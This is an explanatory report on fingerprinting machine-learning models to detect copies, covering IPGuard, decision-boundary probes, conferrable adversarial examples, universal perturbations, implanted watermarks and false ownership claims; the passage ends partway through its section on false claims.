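# Fingerprinting classification models without modifying them, and why the methods do not carry over to large language models

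## Recognising a copied model without altering it

Model fingerprinting is a set of tests for whether one machine-learning model was derived from another. The tests compare traits that both models already have, without changing either model. Researchers began developing them in about 2019 for classifiers, which assign each input one label from a short fixed list. For example, a classifier might label a photograph with the kind of animal it shows. Interest has since moved to large language models, which answer in free text, and many of the methods developed for classifiers do not work on them.

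In a typical dispute, one company, the owner, spends heavily on training a model, and a rival then opens a service that behaves in a suspiciously similar way. The owner wants to know whether the rival's model (the suspect model) came from its own (the source model). It cannot look inside the rival's servers, so it can only send inputs, as any customer can, and read the responses. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same aim for language models, using only the responses to queries.

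Such doubts about a model's origin are fairly common. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer intercepted Cursor's network traffic and found the Kimi model's ID in it. "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base," Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes an authorised commercial partnership, so this was not theft. The developer could identify the base model from its ID, whereas fingerprinting is meant for services that don't reveal one.

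### How classifiers and language models answer

A classifier computes one raw score, a logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₖ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The model returns the label with the highest probability, which is always the label with the highest logit. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model returns "cat". If a slight adjustment to the model changes the cat and dog logits to 1.8 and 1.1, it still returns "cat". A small adjustment changes the label only where the two highest logits nearly tie. The inputs at which they tie exactly form the decision boundary, and *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) takes its fingerprints from inputs near it.

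A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, applies softmax, picks one token, appends it and starts again. A single step is much like a classifier whose labels are the vocabulary, but an answer usually takes many steps. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities at each step. A language model's output space, meaning the set of all answers it can give, is therefore every possible token sequence rather than a classifier's handful of labels.

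The output also depends on the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

### What happens to a copy, and what the owner can see

Few people who take over a model run it unchanged. They may fine-tune it by training it further on new data, or prune it by deleting the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that contribute least. They may also quantise it, storing the weights at lower precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32, or merge its weights with those of other models. These changes can have a practical purpose and need not be meant as a disguise. For example, a pruned or quantised model can fit on a phone when the original would not. The owner needs a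 test that still identifies the model after such changes.

Another way to copy a model is model extraction, in which the copier queries the source model many times and trains a new model on the answers, without using the source model's weights. The closely related term distillation covers any training of a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", including a laboratory's legitimate distillation of its own models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers responded that the evidence was missing. Comparing the two models' weights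 would not settle such a dispute, because extraction copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights.

Whether an extracted model counts as a derivative depends on the definition. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey with a large benchmark, defines a derived model as one that inherits a substantial portion of the source's learned parameters. Read strictly, this definition excludes extracted models, but the benchmark counts distilled models as derivatives. The broader reading is more useful here. A derivative is any model made from the source model, by any method, and an independent model is one made without using the source.

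The owner's access to the suspect model also varies. With white-box access, the owner can inspect the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes before producing its answer. Openly published models allow this. In July 2025 an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper asserting an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that the comparison rested largely on the distribution of attention parameters, the weights that govern how a language model relates tokens to one another. Huawei's laboratory replied that it had developed and trained the model independently, and the high similarity score did not settle the dispute even though the weights were available.

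With black-box access to a suspect model, the owner can only send queries and read answers. The owner still has full access to its own model, and most methods use this difference. In *Stemma* (2026), a recent method for language models, the owner reads the source model's logits while building the fingerprint but gets only text from the suspect. Cao and colleagues assume similarly limited access for classifiers. Their test uses only the predicted label, although some services return a probability for every label.

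### Extract and Verify

Cao and colleagues define fingerprinting as a pair of functions. Extract takes the source model and produces a fingerprint. Verify takes that fingerprint and a suspect model and returns 1 for a match, otherwise 0. In their method, the fingerprint is a list of n chosen inputs, called probes, each paired with the source model's label for it. The owner sends the probes to the suspect and counts how many of its labels agree with those in the fingerprint. If m agree, the matching rate is m/n, and Verify returns 1 when this rate reaches a threshold the owner has fixed.

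Shao and colleagues restate the same two functions for language models but let Extract return a wider range of things, such as statistics of the weights or features of the generated text. A result of 1 does not prove theft in either version. Cao and colleagues treat it as grounds for collecting other evidence and perhaps filing a lawsuit. The test also does not find suspects, so somebody has to notice first that a service looks familiar.

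A good fingerprint must not change the source model's accuracy, and extracting it from a finished model guarantees this. It must also recognise an unmodified copy. Robustness and uniqueness are harder to achieve. Robustness is the share of derivatives that the test recognises, and uniqueness is the share of independent models that it correctly identifies as not copied. Extraction should also be efficient, because an owner who updates a model regularly must extract a new fingerprint each time.

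Robustness and uniqueness pull against each other through the threshold. The following table uses invented matching rates for eight suspects.

| Suspect model | Matching rate | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | match | match | match |
| Quantised copy | 0.96 | match | match | match |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.85 | match | match | no match |
| Heavily pruned copy | 0.58 | match | no match | no match |
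| Independent: same design, same training data | 0.66 | match | no match | no match |
| Independent: other design, same data | 0.40 | no match | no match | no match |
| Independent: same design, other data | 0.22 | no match | no match | no match |
| Independent: other design, other data | 0.10 | no match | no match | no match |
| **Robustness** | | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| **Uniqueness** | | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

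At a threshold of 0.5, the test identifies all four derivatives but also wrongly flags one independently developed model. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes this false positive, but the test then misses the pruned copy. No threshold classifies every model correctly, because the pruned copy agrees with the source less often than the independent model of the same design does.

A false match is more harmful than a missed derivative, because it can lead the owner to accuse an innocent developer, while a miss leaves the owner no worse off than before. Small error rates also add up when an owner screens many models. For example, a test with a uniqueness of 0.99 will wrongly match an average of ten out of 1,000 independent models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, therefore want results reported as a true positive rate at a fixed maximum false positive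 rate, which in this report's terms is robustness at a guaranteed minimum uniqueness.

The AUC is a common way to score a method without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen derivative has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent model. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, the derivative has the higher rate in 15 of the 16 possible pairings, so the AUC is about 0.94.

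Cao and colleagues point out that AUC ignores the size of the gap between the two groups. If the pruned copy's rate rose from 0.58 to 0.67, the AUC would be a perfect 1, although only a threshold between 0.66 and 0.67 would separate the groups. An owner who has to fix the threshold before seeing every suspect would almost certainly miss that range. Cao and colleagues therefore take the smaller of robustness and uniqueness at each threshold and average it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They call this the area under the robustness-uniqueness curves, or ARUC. For the invented table, ARUC is about 0.52, and raising the pruned copy's rate to 0.67 changes it by less than 0.01.

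### Fingerprints and watermarks

The older way to mark a model as one's own is a watermark, a signal that the owner adds by training or editing the model. Some watermarks are in the weights. Others are odd answers to selected inputs, which the owner trains into the model by adding images with labels of its choosing to the training data. If a suspect model later gives those images the same labels, the owner treats it as a match.

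Verifying a watermark looks just like the fingerprint test, but the preparation differs and has drawbacks. Cao and colleagues cite a watermark of only 20 inputs that lowered a classifier's test accuracy by 0.5% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For comparison, a redesign of one leading network had improved accuracy on the same task by about 1%. Shao and colleagues add that the extra training requires more computation and that the watermark has to be in place before release. An owner cannot mark copies that people have already downloaded.

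That last objection is solid, but the other two depend on the method, as *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates. Its procedure trains a language model to give a fixed reply, the Japanese word for hedgehog, when it receives a secret key made of obscure characters that no ordinary user would type. Ten keys and at most 60 training examples are enough, and marking a model with 13 billion parameters takes under a minute on a single processor. The paper reports no harm to normal behaviour overall, though the variant that updates all the weights lowered scores on standard benchmarks.

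One advantage of watermarks is that the owner of a secret key can show that a model gives a reply nobody would produce by accident, whereas Liu and colleagues describe fingerprint evidence as generally probabilistic. *PREE* (2025), which presents another implanted mark, also objects that traits that were not implanted are of little use when the suspect model's weights are unavailable, though this applies to comparisons of weights and not to tests that need only queries.

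The hedgehog method is a fingerprint by its title, which illustrates how inconsistently the literature uses "fingerprint" and "watermark". *Instructional Fingerprinting* distinguishes them by purpose: a watermark traces a model's output, while a fingerprint protects the model itself. It complains in a footnote that others have abused the word "watermark". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that "model fingerprinting" once referred only to methods that leave the model unaltered, but they also apply it to methods that alter the model. They call the two kinds intrinsic and invasive. Shao and colleagues keep to the narrow sense and classify implanted marks as watermarks. *AdaptPrint* (2026) also uses the narrow sense, tying fingerprints to a model's intrinsic characteristics. Liu and colleagues do the same, and they complain of "terminological confusion", citing instructional fingerprinting as their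 example.

The narrow sense of "fingerprint" is better for judging what carries over from classifiers to language models, because an implanted reply works by a different mechanism from a trait the model already had. From here on, this report uses "fingerprint" for something the owner extracts from a finished model and "watermark" for something the owner puts in, even where a cited paper uses the terms differently.

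## Probe inputs near the decision boundary

Two accurate classifiers agree on most ordinary inputs because both are usually right. If each correctly labels 91% of a set of test photographs, both are correct on at least 82% of them, even if the classifiers were trained independently. Agreement on such photographs is therefore weak evidence of copying. An owner needs inputs whose predicted labels depend on the random details of a particular training run, and the early methods searched for them near the decision boundary.

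### Why separate training runs draw different boundaries

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, so each run produces a different model. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) illustrates this with two models that have the same test accuracy but different decision boundaries.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained each network several times from different random starts, including a ResNet20, a compact image classifier that reached 90% test accuracy. The weights of any two finished runs were almost orthogonal, about as unrelated as two random directions. Their predictions also differed far more than those of snapshots from a single run.

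A fine-tuned copy, by contrast, begins at the source model's weights and tends to stay near them. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained image network on new tasks. On one set of photographs, the fine-tuned network ended at a distance of 165 from its starting weights, while two networks trained from scratch on the same photographs ended 815 apart. Two fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes, and averaging their weights gave a network that still worked. Averaging two networks trained from scratch gave a poor one, even when both started from the same random weights. The study did not measure decision boundaries, but its results explain why a copy should keep most of the original's boundary.

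The contrast is less stark than it sounds, because separate runs still have much in common. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, drew planes through sets of three training images and compared the labels that two networks gave at 2,500 points on each plane. Two runs of a ResNet-18 agreed at 83.74% of the points, and two runs of a small vision transformer agreed at 75.13%. They concluded that runs of one architecture have strongly similar boundaries. Oddly, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, cite the same work as evidence that boundaries are highly specific to each model.

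The numbers are consistent with both readings. The general layout of the regions recurs from run to run, but the ResNet-18 runs still disagreed at about one point in six, and a fingerprint needs only points where models disagree. The owner can find such points by searching for a direction in which the source model's boundary lies unusually close to a given image. A separately trained network will seldom have its boundary at the same place in that direction.

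### Frontier stitching

Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, used inputs near the boundary but also adjusted the model, so their method is a watermark. It relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier give the wrong label. The owner creates them with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, choosing whichever direction increases the model's error.

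Some of the altered images cross the boundary and get a wrong label, while others move closer to it but keep the right one. The owner collects equal numbers of both as a secret key and fine-tunes the model until it labels them all correctly. Fine-tuning shifts the boundary so that the images that had crossed it are back on the correct side, while the others keep it from moving much elsewhere. The name "stitching" comes from this adjustment of the boundary.

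To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the key inputs and counts the wrong labels. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unrelated model has an even chance of being right on each key input, because each input lies between two labels. On that assumption, an unrelated model makes fewer than 42 errors on 100 inputs less than 5% of the time, so they count fewer than 42 errors as a match. In tests on handwritten digits, this threshold usually left enough room for changes to a copied model. Pruning 75% of the weights of a convolutional network, the usual design for images, caused errors on fewer than four of the 100 key inputs on average. But pruning half the weights of a recurrent network caused errors on about 60 inputs, which erased the watermark, although the network still had 98.7% accuracy.

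The even-chance assumption is weak because the key's expected labels are the correct ones, so an independent model can pass the test just by being good at the task. Some independent networks did pass when ε was 0.025 or 0.1. None passed at 0.5, where the distortion was strong enough to mislead the independent networks too. Embedding a key of 100 inputs also reduced the accuracy of the simplest of the three networks by an average of 0.8%, though the recurrent network lost almost nothing.

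### How IPGuard searches for probes

Cao and colleagues circulated IPGuard in 2019 and published it in 2021. It also uses inputs near the decision boundary, but without the fine-tuning. The owner records the label that the finished source model gives each probe, even if that label is wrong.

Write Zₜ(x) for the logit that the source model gives to label t on input x. The decision boundary, where two labels tie for first place, is then the set

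CB = {x : for some labels i ≠ j, Zᵢ(x) = Zⱼ(x) ≥ Zₜ(x) for every other label t}

This set takes up a negligible part of the space of possible images, so drawing images at random would almost never hit it. Cao and colleagues instead search for an x that minimises the following loss:

ReLU(Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x)), with the maximum over all labels t other than i and j

ReLU(s) is s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. The label i is the one the source model gives to the starting image, j is a target label the owner chooses, and k is a margin. The first term is zero when the score for j exceeds the score for i by at least k. The second is zero when no third label scores higher than i. When the loss is zero, j therefore has the highest score and i the second highest.

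Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives the starting image the logits (4, 1, 0), with i = 1, j = 2 and k = 2. The first term is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 and the second is ReLU(0 − 4) = 0, so the loss is 5. The search now changes only the image, using gradient descent. It calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Here, that means lowering the first logit relative to the second.

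After some steps the logits might be (2, 4.1, 0). The first term is now ReLU(2 − 4.1 + 2) = ReLU(−0.1) = 0, the second is also 0, and the search stops. The source model gives the altered image label 2, and the owner stores the image with that label. If the logits had been (2, 4.1, 3), the second term would have been 1 and the search would have continued. The runner-up would have been label 3, so the image would have been next to the wrong boundary.

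The margin k determines how far past the boundary a probe ends up. With k = 0, the search could stop at an exact tie, where the slightest change to the model might flip the label. With k = 2, the label survives any modification that narrows the gap between the two logits by less than 2. A larger k therefore makes the fingerprint more robust, but it also pushes the probe deeper into the region of label j, where independent models are more likely to give label j as well, which reduces uniqueness. In the experiments, overall performance rose and then fell as k increased, except on ImageNet, where it had not begun to fall by k = 200.

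Cao and colleagues also varied the starting image and the target label. They got the best results by starting from a training image and aiming for the label that the source model considered least likely. They suspect that the boundary with such an unlikely label is more specific to the individual model. They allowed the search 1,000 steps for each probe, but it usually needed only a few.

Verification compares only labels. Cao and colleagues used 100 probes, and trying as many as 10,000 brought a negligible improvement.

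With ten labels, random guessing would match about 10% of the probes, but an independent model can match even fewer. Each probe is a photograph altered slightly to mislead one particular network into giving an improbable target label. Another network will often still give the original label, or some other label that isn't the target, and so match almost none of the probes. This is an advantage over frontier stitching, where a good independent model tends to give the expected answers because they are correct.

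### What Cao and colleagues measured

Cao and colleagues used three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes; and ImageNet, which has 1,000. For each collection, they fingerprinted one source model and tested the fingerprint on derivatives of that model and on independent models.

They made the derivatives in six ways. Two fine-tuned either the last layer or the whole network. Two more reset the last layer to random weights before training resumed. The last two pruned the model, one by removing individual weights and the other by removing whole filters, which are groups of weights that detect a pattern in the image. They retrained each pruned model and kept pruning until accuracy had dropped by more than 3%.

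For each CIFAR dataset, the independent models included 50 networks with the source model's architecture, trained on the same data from different random initializations. They also included 20 networks of two other architectures and ten random forests, which are classifiers built from decision trees. For ImageNet, the independent models were ten ready-made networks of other architectures.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
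|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Source model | ResNet20 | WRN-22-4 | ResNet50 |
| Accuracy of the source model | 91% | 75% | 75% |
| Derivatives | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Independent models | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Lowest matching rate of a derivative | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Highest matching rate of an independent model | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ARUC, IPGuard | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
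| ARUC, Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Time for 100 probes, IPGuard | 38 seconds | 4.2 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| Time for 100 probes, Carlini–Wagner attack | 5.6 hours | 8.5 hours | 33.9 hours |

On CIFAR-10, 11 of the 15 derivatives matched on every probe. The lowest match rate among the derivatives was 0.71, for a model that had lost seven sixteenths of its filters in most layers and whose accuracy had fallen to 88%. The highest rate among the independent models was 0.09, for a network with the source model's architecture. Any threshold between these two rates would have classified all 95 suspects correctly. The separation was just as clear with 1,000 labels, although a language model has far more possible outputs.

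With R(τ) and U(τ) for the robustness and uniqueness at threshold τ, the formula for the ARUC is

ARUC = ∫₀¹ min{R(τ), U(τ)} dτ

This is the area under the lower of the two curves at each threshold. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.94 because the most heavily pruned models fail at thresholds above 0.71, and some independent models pass at thresholds below 0.09.

The table also compares IPGuard with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a method for making adversarial examples. The attack looks for the smallest change to an image that produces the target label, so it also finds inputs close to the boundary. It identified derivatives about as well as IPGuard but took roughly 530 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 16 times as long on ImageNet. The extra time is spent keeping the change too small for a person to notice, which a fingerprint doesn't require. On CIFAR-100, IPGuard's changes were about twice as large as the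 attack's.

Adversarial examples that take less computation to generate did much worse. The fast gradient sign method takes a single large step and often lands far beyond the boundary. On CIFAR-10 its ARUC was 0.63, and one independent network matched 78% of its probes, more than some of the derivatives did. This is good evidence that closeness to the boundary matters and that misleading the source model is not enough.

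### Limits of the evidence

Cao and colleagues lacked the resources to test model extraction, and they say a copier might defeat the method through distillation. They also lacked the resources to train their own ImageNet networks, so their ImageNet experiment includes no independently trained model with the source's architecture. On both CIFAR datasets, such models were the hardest to tell apart from derivatives, so the ImageNet experiment was an easier test of uniqueness.

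Two features of the design also favour the method. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned and retrained the derivatives on the source model's own training data, whereas a real copier would often have different data. They also report results for the value of k that gave the best ARUC on the suspects being tested, but an owner has to choose k before seeing the suspect model.

IPGuard did far worse in later tests by Yang and colleagues, who tried it on 120 derivatives of a ResNet-18 source model and 120 independent models, all for CIFAR-10. The overall AUC was 0.715, whereas Cao and colleagues' matching rates imply an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.999 for models pruned without retraining, but it fell to 0.741 for fine-tuned models and to 0.559, barely better than guessing, for distilled copies.

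*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures on CIFAR-10: 0.675 for a ResNet-18 and 0.821 for a MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones. The two papers come from the same research group, so they are not fully independent. Each also uses IPGuard as a baseline for its own new method, so the researchers had little incentive to tune it well.

Even so, the gap on fine-tuned copies is hard to dismiss. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models matched the original on every probe. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes through the training data, which may have moved the boundary further. The 2021 figures are best taken as what IPGuard can achieve when k suits the suspect models and the copier makes modest changes.

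### How far from the boundary a probe should lie

Yang and colleagues replace the trial-and-error choice of k with a calculation. They start from an image x that the source model labels with high confidence and find the smallest change δ that takes it to the boundary. They place the probe at x + τδ, where τ = 1 puts the probe on the boundary and larger values put it further past the boundary.

Robustness sets a lower limit on τ. If modifying the model shifts each logit by at most ε, the gap between two logits can shrink by at most 2ε. The gap is zero at the boundary and grows at some rate c with distance, so at the probe it is approximately c(τ − 1)‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The label survives if

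τ > 1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖)

Uniqueness sets an upper limit, because an independent model should go on giving the original label. Suppose that its logit for that label leads all others by at least m on the unaltered image, and that its logits change by at most L per unit of distance. Its lead at the probe has then shrunk by at most 2Lτ‖δ‖, and some of it remains if

τ < m / (2L‖δ‖)

As an invented example, let ‖δ‖ = 0.5, c = 4, ε = 0.5, m = 6 and L = 3. The lower limit is 1.5 and the upper limit is 2, so a probe with τ = 1.75 satisfies both. If heavier fine-tuning doubles ε to 1, the lower limit rises to 2, equal to the upper limit, and no suitable position remains. The owner would then have to try another starting image.

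The limits would be a guarantee if the owner knew ε, m and L for every possible derivative and independent model. Yang and colleagues estimate them from six models of each kind. On CIFAR-10, estimates of m and L close to the worst case left no usable probes. Using the medians instead gave 56 probes and an AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.715 for IPGuard. With medians, however, the inequalities are only a guide to where probes tend to work.

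Geng and colleagues try to ease the conflict by moving probes to where the boundaries between all the labels meet. If a ten-label classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.40, the runner-up next to a single boundary might have 0.35, a gap of only 0.05. Near the meeting point, the other nine labels share the remaining 0.60 about equally, with roughly 0.07 each, so the gap is 0.33. The label is therefore harder to flip, even though the probe hasn't moved deep into one label's region.

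Their AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.893 for the ResNet-18 and 0.936 for the MobileNet-V2. The gain over IPGuard could come from where they place the probes, how they select them, or both. They combine probes into groups of five and keep the groups that best separate nine known derivatives from nine known independent models, whereas IPGuard uses no other models when it builds a fingerprint.

All of these methods need labels with boundaries between them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not directly apply to regression models, which return a continuous number, or to models that learn representations of their inputs without a final classification step. The comparison also fails if a copier retrains a classifier for a different list of labels, because the suspect model's answers no longer correspond to the stored ones.

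## Probe inputs that survive model extraction, and false matches

Unlike a fine-tuned or pruned copy, an extracted copy starts from random weights and learns only from the source model's outputs. It learns roughly which images get which label, but its decision boundary need not match the source model's exactly.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found points where the source model's two highest-scoring labels were almost exactly tied, then sent those points to extracted copies. The copies tended to score one label clearly highest, so their decision boundaries must have been some distance from those points.

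This is a serious problem for IPGuard, whose probes lie just past the decision boundary. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) tested IPGuard on CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained from scratch on a source model's labels. These extracted copies matched the source model on 17.61% of IPGuard's probes on average, and independent models matched it on 16.29%. The AUC for distinguishing the two groups was 0.63.

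An extracted copy learns from the source model's labels, including the wrong ones, whereas an independent model learns from correct labels. Lukas and colleagues reasoned that some of the source model's mistakes should therefore appear in its copies but not in independent models, so they looked for inputs that trigger those mistakes.

### Conferrable adversarial examples

An adversarial example made for one network often fools other networks trained for the same task, a property known as transferability. Lukas and colleagues call an example conferrable if it transfers only to models derived from the source model. The owner can't identify these examples from the source model alone, so has to train both derived and independent models. For CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 extracted copies (surrogates) on the source model's labels and 18 independent models (reference models) on the correct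 labels.

Let S be the set of extracted copies and R the set of independent models. For an altered image x and a wrong label t, Transfer(S, x; t) is the share of models in S that label x as t, and likewise for R. The conferrability score is

Confer(x; t) = Transfer(S, x; t) × (1 − Transfer(R, x; t))

The score is 1 if every copy gives the wrong label and no independent model does. It is 0 if all models give that label, or if none do. If 15 of the 18 copies and 6 of the 18 independent models give the wrong label, the score is 0.83 × 0.67, or about 0.56.

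The search applies gradient descent to the models' average outputs, which change smoothly as the pixels change. It can't raise the score directly because a share of models changes in jumps. Starting from an ordinary photograph, the search raises the copies' average output for some wrong label and lowers the independent models' average output for the same label. Two other terms in the loss move the source model away from its original answer and keep the copies' answers close to the source model's. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε.

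The owner then discards every image that scores below 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, a single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, so a probe passes only if all 18 copies and none of the independent models give the target label. To verify a suspect model, the owner counts matching labels on 100 probes, as in IPGuard.

This fingerprint reached an AUC of 1.0 on ten retrained copies and independent models that were not used in the search. It also matched copies made by three other extraction methods, copies with different architectures, and models that Lukas and colleagues had fine-tuned or pruned. It failed on copies trained to resist adversarial examples and on some that started from a network pretrained on other images.

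Independent models still match many of the probes, despite the perfect AUC. With ε at 0.01, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, new extracted copies matched 85% of the probes and new independent models matched 42%. With ε at 0.15, the figures were 98% and 75%. A larger change to the image improves robustness but harms uniqueness, much as a larger margin k does in IPGuard. Lukas and colleagues suggest that natural confusions between classes partly explain the matches by independent models. Many of their probes cause a cat to be classified as a dog or a car as a truck, and another network that misclassifies the cat will probably label it a dog too.

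The owner therefore needs a high threshold, which Lukas and colleagues set by experiment to between 63% and 87%, depending on ε. The scores were nearly perfect on the 36 models used in the search but averaged only 0.49 on new models, which suggests that 36 models are too few to represent all the copies and independent models an owner might encounter.

A second experiment used small versions of ImageNet photographs in 100 classes, with 14 copies and 15 independent models of several architectures. The lowest matching rate among the copies was 76%, and the highest among the independent models was 61%. This 15-point gap is much narrower than the one Cao and colleagues reported for copies that had only been fine-tuned or pruned.

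Training dozens of extra networks is practical for CIFAR-10, but Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be for datasets on which training even one model is prohibitively expensive. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of models that must be trained by using checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training. Checkpoints of the source model replace extra derivatives, and checkpoints of an independent model replace extra independent models. In the main tests, LiteGuard used only one trained model of each kind and still reached an AUC of 0.936 on CIFAR-100.

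LiteGuard also doesn't rely on matching labels. Each probe has its own small scoring function, which turns the suspect's numerical output into a number between 0 and 1, and the owner averages these numbers over all the probes. The method therefore works on models that don't output labels, such as one that predicts a property of proteins, where its AUC was 0.902. However, it requires the suspect service to return numerical outputs.

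### Universal adversarial perturbations

Peng and colleagues look for a pattern across the model's whole decision boundary rather than individual mistakes. At each point on the boundary, one direction is the shortest way across. An ordinary adversarial example reflects that direction near one image. Across the whole boundary, most of these directions lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so they are combinations of relatively few basic directions. One well-chosen change can therefore push most images over the boundary.

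Such a change is called a universal adversarial perturbation. It is a single pattern v, of length at most ξ, for which

P(label of x + v ≠ label of x) ≥ 1 − δ

where x is a random input and δ is small. The patterns that Peng and colleagues used changed the label of more than 80% of images.

They argue that extraction moves individual boundary points but preserves the overall set of directions. To test this, they computed universal perturbations for extracted copies and independent models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They compared how strongly each model's perturbations pointed along the source model's main directions. The discrepancy was about a third as large for the copies as for the independent models.

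An owner can't repeat this comparison on a rival's service, because computing a universal perturbation requires the model's weights. The owner instead adds the source model's pattern to a set of images and observes how the suspect reacts. With f(x) for the suspect's output on image x, the fingerprint is the list

f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(x₁₀₀), f(x₁₀₀ + v)

If v also works on the suspect model, the suspect's confidence in the original labels drops sharply. To cover different parts of the boundary, the owner groups the training images into 100 clusters using the source model's last layer and takes one image from each.

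A second network, the encoder, converts each of these lists into a vector. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is near 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Peng and colleagues trained the encoder on the source model, five extracted copies and five independent models. They used contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of the source model and its copies together and pushes those of independent models away.

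On CIFAR-10, the average similarity to the source model was about 0.99 for extracted copies of every architecture and between 0.05 and 0.30 for independent models. The gap was smaller on TinyImageNet, where the copies scored between 0.73 and 0.82 and the independent models between 0.24 and 0.29. Peng and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the copies having learned less from the source model. Their method's AUC was 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 for IPGuard.

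Some of this advantage could have come from the encoder, which IPGuard lacks. To test this, Peng and colleagues replaced the universal pattern with a separate perturbation of similar size for each image and retrained the encoder. The two groups separated less cleanly, so the universal pattern also contributes to the advantage.

The method needs ten extra models, far fewer than conferrable examples need, but it takes many more queries. Peng and colleagues recommend a statistical test on 20 fingerprints of 100 images each. The owner sends every image with and without the pattern, which takes 4,000 queries, compared with 100 for IPGuard.

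Later results are much less favourable. Yang and colleagues tested universal perturbations on CIFAR-100 against a mixture of fine-tuned, pruned and distilled copies. The AUC was 0.752 (spread 0.045), which is hard to distinguish from IPGuard's 0.708 (spread 0.055). Geng and colleagues also found weak uniqueness, weak robustness or both in the earlier adversarial methods they tried. These results come from the research group behind the earlier retests of IPGuard, so the same reservations apply. Until an outside group repeats the comparison, the AUC of 1.0 is best read as a result for one kind of extraction, with an encoder trained on similar copies.

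### False ownership claims

All these tests assume that the owner is honest. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a dishonest owner who accuses another developer of theft, even though that developer built their model independently.

In this scheme, a dispute involves an accuser, a suspect and a judge. The accuser submits a source model, a set of probes and the expected labels, with a timestamped cryptographic commitment proving that they all existed by a certain date. The judge checks that the commitment predates the suspect's model, and that the source and suspect models both give the expected wrong labels on more than a threshold share of the probes.

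The timestamp prevents the accuser from tailoring the probes to the suspect's model, but a dishonest accuser can produce a false match without doing so. In the method of Lukas and colleagues, the owner rejects probes that fool independent models. A dishonest accuser can skip that step and look for probes that fool as many independent models as possible. Such probes will probably also fool models that don't exist yet, and the judge sees only a high matching rate.

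Whether the claim succeeds depends on the threshold. Liu and colleagues consider three ways for the judge to set it. The threshold most lenient towards accusers is the highest matching rate among independent models, and the strictest is the lowest rate among extracted copies. The third averages over models of both kinds. The table gives their results for the conferrable-example method.

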